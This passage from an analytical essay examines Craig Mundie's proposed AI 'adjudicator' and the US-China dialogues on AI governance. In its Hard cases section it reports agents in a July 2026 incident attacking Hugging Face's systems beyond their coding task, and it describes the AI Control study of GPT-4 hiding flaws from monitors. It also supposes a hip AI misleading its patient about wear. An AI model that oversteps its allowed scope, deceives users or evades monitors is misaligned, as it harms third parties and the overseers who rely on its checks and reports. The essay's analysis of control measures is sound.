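5. If the action passes, the adjudicator signs it, presumably with a cryptographic mark that other machines can verify, and the action goes ahead. If the action fails, the adjudicator withholds its signature.

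The design resembles the data wrapper that Mundie proposed in 2014, but it applies to an AI's actions instead of personal data. He told Marketplace that he and others had built "at least prototypes", but he does not seem to have published a technical design or any test results.

Related work suggests that the basic mechanism can work for a narrow set of rules. "Constitutional Classifiers" (Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes small AI filters that check a model's inputs and outputs for help with weapons such as nerve agents. In an automated test, the filters cut the share of successful attempts to trick the model from 86% to 4.4%. They required about 24% more computation and made the model refuse only slightly more ordinary requests. Mundie's adjudicator would have to check against the whole law of every participating country. Legal codes are far less precise than a list of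 forbidden weapons, and they use phrases such as "reasonable care" that courts argue about for decades.

### A smart hip in Ohio

Friedman asks readers to imagine that the world's best hip replacement comes from China and contains Chinese AI, which learns about the patient's body and adjusts its movements in real time. He would refuse it unless both countries had agreed to put a common ethical architecture into such devices. If a surgeon in Ohio implanted one with an adjudicator inside, US rules would apply because the hip would be operating in the United States.

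If the patient stumbles, the AI might propose stiffening the joint. If the adjudicator finds that the change is within the limits American regulators approved, it signs the command and the motor moves. But a fall takes about a second, which leaves no time to interpret a statute, so in practice the adjudicator would have to approve a range of movements in advance and examine only the exceptions.

That night the AI proposes to send a record of the patient's walking to the manufacturer in China. Since 2025 the United States has restricted many transfers of health data to China, but only in bulk, meaning data on more than 10,000 people. It might therefore be lawful to send one patient's record alone but not as part of a larger collection. An adjudicator that has access only to its own hip's inputs and outputs can't tell which is happening. It would need a record of what all the other hips had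 sent, and that shared record might itself become a privacy risk.

Later the patient asks the hip's phone app whether the joint is wearing out. It is wearing slightly, but the AI proposes to say that all is well so that the patient keeps exercising. If no written law covers the reply, the adjudicator turns to doxa, and the shared belief in honesty counts against the reply. But some families and doctors would think it kinder to spare a patient bad news, so the adjudicator also needs a way to weigh one shared belief against another. Neither source explains how it would do that.

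The signature protects the patient only if the motor and the radio reject unsigned commands. The Chinese manufacturer builds both, and could add a hidden path around the adjudicator. As with the data wrapper, the software depends on reliable hardware, so somebody would have to inspect the artificial hip. The patient would still be better off, because an inspector can take a sample device apart before surgery, while nobody can list in advance everything a learning system will do.

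### Hard cases

The wiki is appealing because it avoids the negotiation that would probably defeat any other global scheme. The problem arises when one action involves two countries. Suppose an AI agent in Shanghai writes to a customer in Chicago. If both countries only prohibit things, the adjudicator can obey both by blocking whatever either prohibits, since doing nothing is always lawful. The country with stricter censorship would then control what people in the two countries could say to each other. If Chinese law required the agent to hand over the customer's details and American law forbade it, even doing nothing would break Chinese law.

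Mundie comes closest to a reply when he tells Thoman that reconciling the rules of different societies is a "complex, high-dimensional problem" that AI handles better than people do. An AI might well find a compromise that human negotiators had missed, but it can't when one law demands exactly what another forbids. Governments would then have to agree on whose law takes priority, which is the sort of negotiation the wiki was supposed to avoid.

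Abusive laws are a more serious problem. In a country where criticising the president is a crime, the adjudicator would refuse to help a citizen write a critical letter on any device. Doxa wouldn't protect the citizen, because the adjudicator consults it only when no written law applies. A government could also edit its page of the wiki and change how every machine in the country behaves the next morning. Mundie told Marketplace that authoritarian governments may see AI as a wonderful way to watch and control their people, but he doesn't seem to have explained how his scheme would avoid helping them.

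The publisher's summary of *An Interview with Craig Mundie* (Mundie, 2025), from June 2025, describes an earlier version of the proposal with three sources of rules: positive law, doxa and natural law, meaning moral principles that bind everyone whatever the statutes say. Friedman's column, three months later, does not mention natural law. It describes doxa as universal principles, while the summary describes it as cultural norms. If universal principles could overrule a statute, the adjudicator might protect the letter-writer, but China and the United States would then have to agree on the principles. I don't see how Mundie can both leave every country free to write its own rules and guarantee everyone some minimum of rights. The scheme would at least stop products from applying their home country's rules abroad, so a Chinese device sold in Ohio would not apply Chinese censorship there.

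Some AIs would have no adjudicator, because the developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters and anyone can run it on their own computers without the wrapper. Mundie told Marketplace that a trust system would separate those who want to cooperate from those who don't, and governments could then use economic and other powers against the second group. Friedman describes a zone of trusted AI that outsiders could trade with or connect to only if they complied. Banks and shops inside the zone could refuse unsigned requests, much as a web browser warns against a site without a valid certificate.

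This would put pressure on companies and countries that want to sell things, but it would do much less against a criminal who privately runs a model to design a poison. Mundie seems to accept this, since he hopes only to "slow down the emergence of uncontrolled activities". He applied a stricter standard to a ban on AGI, which he called a lost cause unless every actor on the planet obeyed. If slowing such activities is enough to justify his scheme, it might justify a ban too. He could fairly answer that his scheme lets its members keep the benefits of AI, which gives them more reason to stay in.

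The hardest case is an adjudicator that is itself misaligned. Mundie admits that using AI to govern AI "leads you to a whole other set of questions" and has "some scary aspects". He comes closest to an answer when he suggests to Thoman that special AIs could be fine-tuned to be "very, very focused on protecting human civilization". A specialised judge has two advantages. It answers one kind of question, so people can test it on thousands of cases where they know the right verdict, and its only power is to refuse. But an AI may fool a judge that is much less capable than itself, and an equally capable judge may be no easier for people to verify than the original system.

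Some evidence suggests that a weaker judge can still help. In "AI Control" (2023), Greenblatt and colleagues had GPT-4 write computer programs and try to hide flaws in them. The older GPT-3.5 looked for suspicious code, and people reviewed a small share of the programs. Together they caught many of the flaws. Mundie's principle that only AI can regulate AI leaves out human reviewers, and I think he should include them. An adjudicator that was right 99.9% of the time would still make 1,000 mistakes in every million decisions, and people would have to hear the appeals.

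An incident from July 2026 shows both the appeal and the risk of the idea. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), OpenAI gave some agents a coding test, but they attacked the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face, instead. One agent noted in its reasoning that this was "outside intended scope", then carried on because its peers were doing it. An adjudicator should do well here, because hacking another company is illegal in every major economy and the agent had recognised that it was going too far. The human investigators then had so much evidence to examine that they had to delegate much of the analysis to what they called "often-unreliable AI agents". Mundie is right that people alone can't keep up, but the AI available to help them was too unreliable to be the final judge.

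### Teaching morals with fables

Written law is fairly easy to put into a wiki, but doxa is harder because nobody has written it down as rules. Mundie proposes teaching it through stories. Friedman says he learned that lying was wrong from the tale of George Washington and the cherry tree, and argues that fables turn complex truths into a form that machines can absorb. He reports that around March 2025, Mundie and some colleagues used 200 fables from two countries to train a large language model in rudimentary moral reasoning. Mundie told him that the experiment was small but "showed promise".

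Nothing else about it seems to be public. The column does not name the countries or the model, or say how anyone measured the promise, and no paper or data appear to have followed. Friedman compares the training to teaching a young child who knows nothing of right and wrong, which can't be quite right if the model was an ordinary one, since such models have already been trained on most of the famous fables many times. A useful test would compare the model before and after training, and compare training on fables with training on 200 stories that have no moral. It would also need to check what the model did when lying was to its advantage, because a model may be able to state the moral of a fable and still ignore it.

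Anthropic has published better evidence that stories can work. "Teaching Claude Why" (Kutasov and colleagues, May 2026) reports experiments on older versions of Claude, the company's AI model. Training on stories about AIs behaving well improved the model's conduct, and so did training on documents about its constitution. Training it to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its misbehaviour to about zero on one test of fictional dilemmas. Training it directly on cases like those in the test improved its score but not its behaviour in separate audits.

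This makes Mundie's experiment more plausible than it might sound, though Anthropic's stories were about AIs and his were presumably about animals and people. But in December 2026 Jack Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a particular problem for doxa, because the adjudicator needs it in situations that no lawmaker foresaw, which are also the least likely to resemble its training stories.

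### Work at Stanford

The January 2026 talk was meant to start a larger project. The Internet Society's *Entering a New Era of Human Civilization* (2026) says that the framework came out of conversations with leaders in the United States, Europe and China and had "now arrived at Stanford" as part of a new initiative across several departments to research trust in AI. As of early December 2026, the initiative does not seem to have published a design, a rules wiki or a test of an adjudicator.

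*Thomas Friedman and Craig Mundie on AI* (2026), published by Starling Lab, one of the hosts, connects the evening with the lab's work on cryptographically sealing photographs and documents from the moment someone records them. Sealing helps people establish where a file came from, but it doesn't help them decide whether an AI should be allowed to act on it.

Pentland (2026) describes related work with a narrower aim in *Trusted AI*. He wrote in July that he had joined academics from Stanford, Berkeley and MIT who were working out the details of a recent US–China agreement on trustworthy AI agents in trade and finance. He does not mention Mundie or an adjudicator. He thinks the technical path in this area is reasonably clear because merchants and banks have spent centuries agreeing on how things should work, but that aligning AI with the values of different cultures is much harder. If he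 is right, an adjudicator would be most likely to work for something like a cross-border payment, where both countries already want roughly the same rules, and least likely to work for the unwritten morality that Mundie hopes to teach through fables.

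## The dialogue with China and what Mundie draws from it

Mundie wants the United States and China to build his trust system together, so the system depends on what the Chinese want. Since at least 2024 he has discussed AI with well-connected Chinese in a track two dialogue, a series of talks between private citizens rather than serving officials. Many participants in such dialogues are former officials. They cannot commit their governments to anything, which is part of the appeal. An American participant in a similar dialogue said in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that these groups can explore ideas while governments keep "total deniability". He added that serving officials rarely have time for a hundred hours of talks or a fifty-page study.

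### The CPIFA meetings

Mundie's Chinese counterpart is the Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs (CPIFA), which conducts unofficial diplomacy and has close ties to the foreign ministry. The dialogue's second meeting was held by video on 7 August 2024, according to CPIFA's *The Second Meeting of the China-U.S. AI Track Two Dialogue* (2024). Wang Chao, the institute's president and a former vice foreign minister, chaired the Chinese side. Mundie and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, co-chaired the American side. The same three people led the third meeting, also by video, on 28 February 2025, according to CPIFA's *The Third Meeting of the China-U.S. AI Track Two Dialogue* (2025).

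The institute has published very little about what anyone said. It called the August discussions "candid and in-depth". It gave the topic of the February discussions as "Current Risks in AI Governance and Proposed Recommendations" and reported that both sides wished to keep talking. It did not list the recommendations or mention any agreement or effect on either government's policy.

CPIFA named seven Chinese members besides Wang, among them Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, and a senior vice-president of the technology company Baidu. On the American side it named only the co-chairs, Mundie and Summers, and described the others as "a rotating set of leaders" from government and industry. The omission matters because Mundie had advised OpenAI and Summers sat on its board at the time of both meetings. Without the other names, outsiders can't tell whether anyone on the American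 side would have argued for restraining companies like OpenAI.

CPIFA doesn't seem to have published an account of the first meeting, or of any since February 2025. Mundie probably still co-chairs the dialogue, since the host of Kaastrup-Larsen's podcast introduced him as current co-chair in March 2026. Summers's position is less clear because he withdrew from public commitments and left OpenAI's board in November 2025, after the release of his correspondence with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein.

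Mundie appeared in public with Cui at a forum in Shanghai on 27 July 2025. The organisers' summary, I-AIIG's *Forum on "Global Development and Governance of Artificial Intelligence"* (2025), paraphrases him as saying that the informal talks on AI began shortly after Kissinger first met Chinese leaders. Kissinger first met them in 1971, so Mundie more likely meant his last visit to Beijing, in July 2023, which would put the first of the talks some time in the following year. Mundie told the podcast that Kissinger used to warn both Chinese and American leaders that their legacy would depend on how well they managed their societies' transition to AI. In Shanghai he urged the two countries to set up stable ways to cooperate, and Cui asked them to avoid a zero-sum mindset.

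### A better-documented dialogue

Some track two talks are less opaque. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing began a dialogue on AI and national security in October 2019. They had held nine rounds by February 2024, according to *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024), an interim report by CISS, the Tsinghua centre that runs the Chinese side.

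The participants found early on that they lacked shared definitions of basic terms, so they wrote a glossary and published it in August 2024. They also agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to launch nuclear weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed this principle in Lima in November 2024 (Brookings, 2025). The dialogue may not have caused the endorsement, since keeping a human in control was already American policy in 2022.

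More than 30 people attended the thirteenth round, in Dubai in November 2025. CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that they discussed how to sort AI risks into tiers and what each side means by "loss of control". They also worked through two scenarios, one about threats from non-state groups and one about AI systems that behave inconsistently.

Another dialogue, on the digital economy, is off the record but releases a joint text and the names of its delegates, as in the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025). Mundie's group may have good reasons for saying less, and participants may speak more freely as a result, but outsiders cannot check what he reports about Chinese opinion.

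### The case for cooperation

Friedman set out the argument in his September 2025 column and called Mundie a partner in forming it. It starts from the claim that AI will soon be in every product, from toasters to pacemakers, and will always be connected and collecting data. This seems broadly right, although a product that never connects to anything poses little threat to national security.

The next claim is that countries ban what they cannot trust. Friedman's example is TikTok, which Trump tried to force its Chinese owner to sell in 2020 because it collected Americans' locations and browsing histories. Cars are a better example, since rules that the United States adopted in January 2025 bar Chinese software from connected cars starting with the 2027 model year. TikTok stayed in the United States after its owner gave up majority control of the American business in January 2026. So governments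 can also demand local owners or local data storage, which requires no common ethical architecture.

Friedman and Mundie then argue that bans will divide the world into closed blocs. Friedman told Chinese economists about a nightmare in which, by 2030, America could sell China only soybeans and China could sell America only soy sauce. So far, trade has held up better than that. The United States barred new equipment from Huawei in 2022, but the two countries still exchanged about $580 billion of goods in 2024. The worry would grow if most of those goods contained AI, and some Chinese officials appear to share it. Tian (2026) reports in *World does not want 'AI Iron Curtain', China's Communist Party mouthpiece says* that People's Daily called AI a "new frontier" for cooperation with the United States. China also has a commercial reason to oppose such a curtain, since it would keep Chinese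 products out of rich markets.

The argument shows that distrust will do more harm, but not that the two countries need one shared system, because less demanding arrangements might deal with the products that worry them most.

### Working groups and a treaty

Mundie's remedy, as Friedman reports it, is modeled on the way the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over nuclear weapons. Engineers in one working group would work out how to apply a trust evaluation system to different AI models. Lawyers in another would draft the rules for adopting it within and between countries. A group of diplomats would persuade other governments to join the zone of trusted AI and protect its members from those that refused.

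He had already called for an agreement in February 2025, when he told Marketplace that the governments furthest ahead in AI would have to recognise that they were better off controlling it for humanity than for any one country. The programme's summary calls this a "treaty-like agreement", a phrase that Mundie does not use in the published interview. He compared AI to nuclear weapons, which countries built first and then tried to stop from spreading. He said he had spent about four years of his own time on a broad architecture with technical, legal, diplomatic and non-proliferation strategies. The working groups look like a shorter version of that architecture.

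The nuclear precedent is encouraging in one way, because only nine countries have the bomb some eighty years after its invention. But the controls work largely because enriched uranium and plutonium are hard to make, whereas anyone with an AI model's parameters can copy it. Friedman concedes that private companies, rather than governments, are creating AI, so the two governments would also have to control firms that compete with one another.

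### Objections to a deal

Verification is the most basic difficulty. The United States could count Soviet missile silos by satellite, but satellites can't show what a program is doing inside a building. Mundie's scheme would work better for exported goods, because the buyer can test a sample. Washington could not use it to find out whether the Chinese army was running an AI without an adjudicator, the checking machine at the centre of his plan, and Beijing would have the same doubt about the Pentagon. Limits on training the largest models might be easier to check, because the data centres are huge and use a great deal of power, but Mundie proposes checking how AI behaves.

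China may also want the talks in order to loosen American controls on the sale of advanced chips. When the two governments first held official talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, the Americans complained about China's "misuse of AI" and the Chinese about "restrictions and pressure" (Keaten and Chan, 2024, *In first AI dialogue, US cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China*). Kimmel, a former American diplomat, notes in *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety* that Chinese state media have since accused the United States of confusing AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably ask for chips in exchange for safety promises that America would struggle to verify.

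This objection has weakened a little. The Commerce Department tightened the chip rules three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, and the two leaders still reached an understanding on military AI. China has also ordered few of the Nvidia chips it is allowed to buy, and Trump said in May that it wanted to develop its own, according to Fudan University. But that understanding required very little of China. A treaty that restricted its companies would be a much larger concession, and Beijing might insist on chips in return.

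American officials also see their country's lead as protection. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, called it the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If America finds the flaws in its software first, it can repair them before attackers can use them. Joint technical work might give away some of that lead, though an adjudicator that checks only a model's inputs and outputs would not require anyone to reveal how the model works.

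A lead in AI doesn't protect anyone once a criminal has a copy of a powerful model, whichever country the model came from. The objections are therefore strong against a treaty covering all AI, but much weaker against cooperation to keep dangerous models away from criminals and terrorists.

### How worried the Chinese are

Mundie has described Chinese attitudes to AI's risks in two ways that are hard to reconcile. In September 2025 Friedman reported that Mundie often sensed in the dialogue that the Chinese were "far more worried about AI's downsides" than many in American industry or government. On the podcast, released in March 2026 but probably recorded around December 2025, Mundie said that "you don't find the same focus" on long-term risks in China. He thought Americans were harming themselves by "wringing" their hands over such risks instead of adopting AI as fast as possible.

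The statements partly concern different people, and a country's experts can easily be more worried than its public. In the first, Mundie compares the Chinese he meets with American executives and officials. On the podcast he was talking mostly about the public and the press, and he recalled polls that put AI's popularity in the low 30s in percentage terms in America and the high 80s in China. His figures match a November 2025 survey by the public relations firm Edelman, in which 32% of Americans and 87% of Chinese said they trusted AI.

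That can't be the whole explanation, because Mundie said on the podcast that his impression came partly from "my interaction with the Chinese in this dialogue". He also said that China's government, as well as its people, was focused on applying AI quickly.

The kind of risk probably matters too. Chinese researchers and officials have more often stressed threats to social stability and state security, such as misinformation and chatbots that get around censorship, according to News Times' *Will Trump and Xi try to slow the AI arms race* (2026). Someone can worry a great deal about these "downsides" and very little about a superintelligence that escapes human control. If Mundie heard concerns of this kind, both of his statements could be accurate. But those concerns would help his plan less than Friedman's column implies, because a government that mainly fears uncensored chatbots wants a different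 adjudicator from one that fears extinction.

The participants may also have shaped the first impression. One of the Chinese members CPIFA named is Zeng Yi, who directs a centre for AI ethics and governance and warned the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI might pose a risk of human extinction. A group that includes him will sound more worried about AI than the average Chinese AI company.

Some influential people in China do talk about long-term risk. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, called for cooperation on catastrophic risks from AI at the Munich Security Conference in February 2026, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. A September 2026 essay published by CISS says that the heads of leading AI laboratories in both countries have begun to speak more openly about preparing for AGI. In a December Bloomberg column, *The AI arms race has a new front*, Thorbecke (2026) argues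 that the Chinese industry is finding it harder to treat safety as a secondary issue. Mundie's description on the podcast was already too simple in early 2026, and it has become less accurate since.

There is little evidence that Mundie went from concern about AI to impatience with the concerned between the two statements. Friedman was arguing for cooperation, and his case depended on China being worried, whereas the podcast is for investors and the question there was why AI's impact lags behind its abilities. By May 2026 Mundie was again calling on the two countries to act together against a danger. He did give the two audiences different reasons to act, however. If the Chinese are more worried than Americans, a deal should be within reach, but if they are simply adopting AI faster, an American might conclude that the United States should race them.

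### Friedman's columns in 2026

In spring 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding flaws in software that the company limited who could use it. Friedman relied on Mundie for a column about it. According to flyingpenguin, whose author is a security specialist, the column quoted Mundie at length, gave his three-step plan for responding and cited no other technical source. Friedman also imagined children accidentally taking down a power grid.

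The blogger compares this to the panic over teenage hackers in 1983 and points out that security researchers have long used automated tools to find flaws. But the new models went beyond those tools. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found vulnerabilities that experts had missed for decades, so Mundie's alarm had independent support.

The blogger also finds it absurd to propose cooperation with China in a week when the United States was restricting China's access to chips. It isn't absurd, since the United States kept advanced technology from the Soviet Union throughout the years when the two negotiated over nuclear weapons. The complaint that Friedman consulted nobody else is stronger, because the plan is weakest on how the two countries would carry it out, and a second expert might have asked about that.

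Mundie's reasoning is clearer in *The U.S. and China Have a Common Foe* (2026), the column Friedman published in The New York Times that May, before Trump's visit to Beijing. Mundie says that the two governments have probed each other's networks for years but held back from serious damage because each could cut the other's power. They had "recreated mutually assured destruction". AI agents that can attack networks by themselves break this balance, because they give small groups the same power at little cost and with almost no expertise. Deterrence works much less well on such groups because they are hard to find and have no power grid of their own to lose.

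He concluded that the two countries whose companies first built such systems must lead in controlling their distribution and building defences, and should cooperate "if only on this narrow issue". This is a much better argument than the one about smart hips and soy sauce, because it requires no agreement about ethics and each country would benefit even if it still distrusted the other.

It would still require more of China than Mundie acknowledges. Anthropic and OpenAI already keep their models' parameters private, while DeepSeek and Alibaba gained much of their international following by giving theirs away. To control distribution, Beijing would have to restrict some of its most successful companies.

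Friedman returned to the subject in September in *Controlar la IA es ahora más importante que la rivalidad* (Friedman, 2026), urging Trump and Xi to contain AI's risks before a crisis forced them to act too late. In November, he predicted in *El gran cambio que se viene en las relaciones USA-China* (Friedman, 2026) that 2027 would be the year when both countries fully understood the scale of AI. These conclusions are close to what Mundie has told him, but they are Friedman's own, and they are not evidence that the Chinese or American governments agree with Mundie.

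### The official talks

The first official talks, held in Geneva in May 2024, produced very limited consensus and no agreement, according to Geopolitechs (2024). Ryan Hass, a former White House official who takes part in the Brookings dialogue, called the meeting "shambolic" and said the two sides had arrived with different ideas of its purpose.

The two countries tried again under Trump. At the Beijing summit in May 2026, he and Xi agreed that their governments should hold a dialogue on AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) confirmed. Bessent said the two countries would set up a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state groups, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). Mundie had asked for something close to this about a week earlier. Nobody involved seems to have credited him, and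 others, including researchers at Brookings, had been making the same case.

Officials held the first session that September as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At a summit in Washington a few days later, the leaders agreed to create a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to disclose. This omission is serious because a government whose own laboratory has lost control of a model has a strong incentive to decide that the incident doesn't qualify. Trump also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he feared losing America's lead.

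In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release. He also warned against illusions about their differences, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the Shenzhen meeting, he announced that Trump and Xi had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This goes further than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but he did not say how either country would check on the other.

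The official talks resemble Mundie's narrow proposal of May 2026 more than his three working groups. The governments are discussing warnings, testing and human control, and have announced no shared adjudicator or trusted zone. Their emphasis on human judgement is also in some tension with his principle that only AI can regulate AI, although a person could make the final decision after an AI had done the checking. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December 2026.
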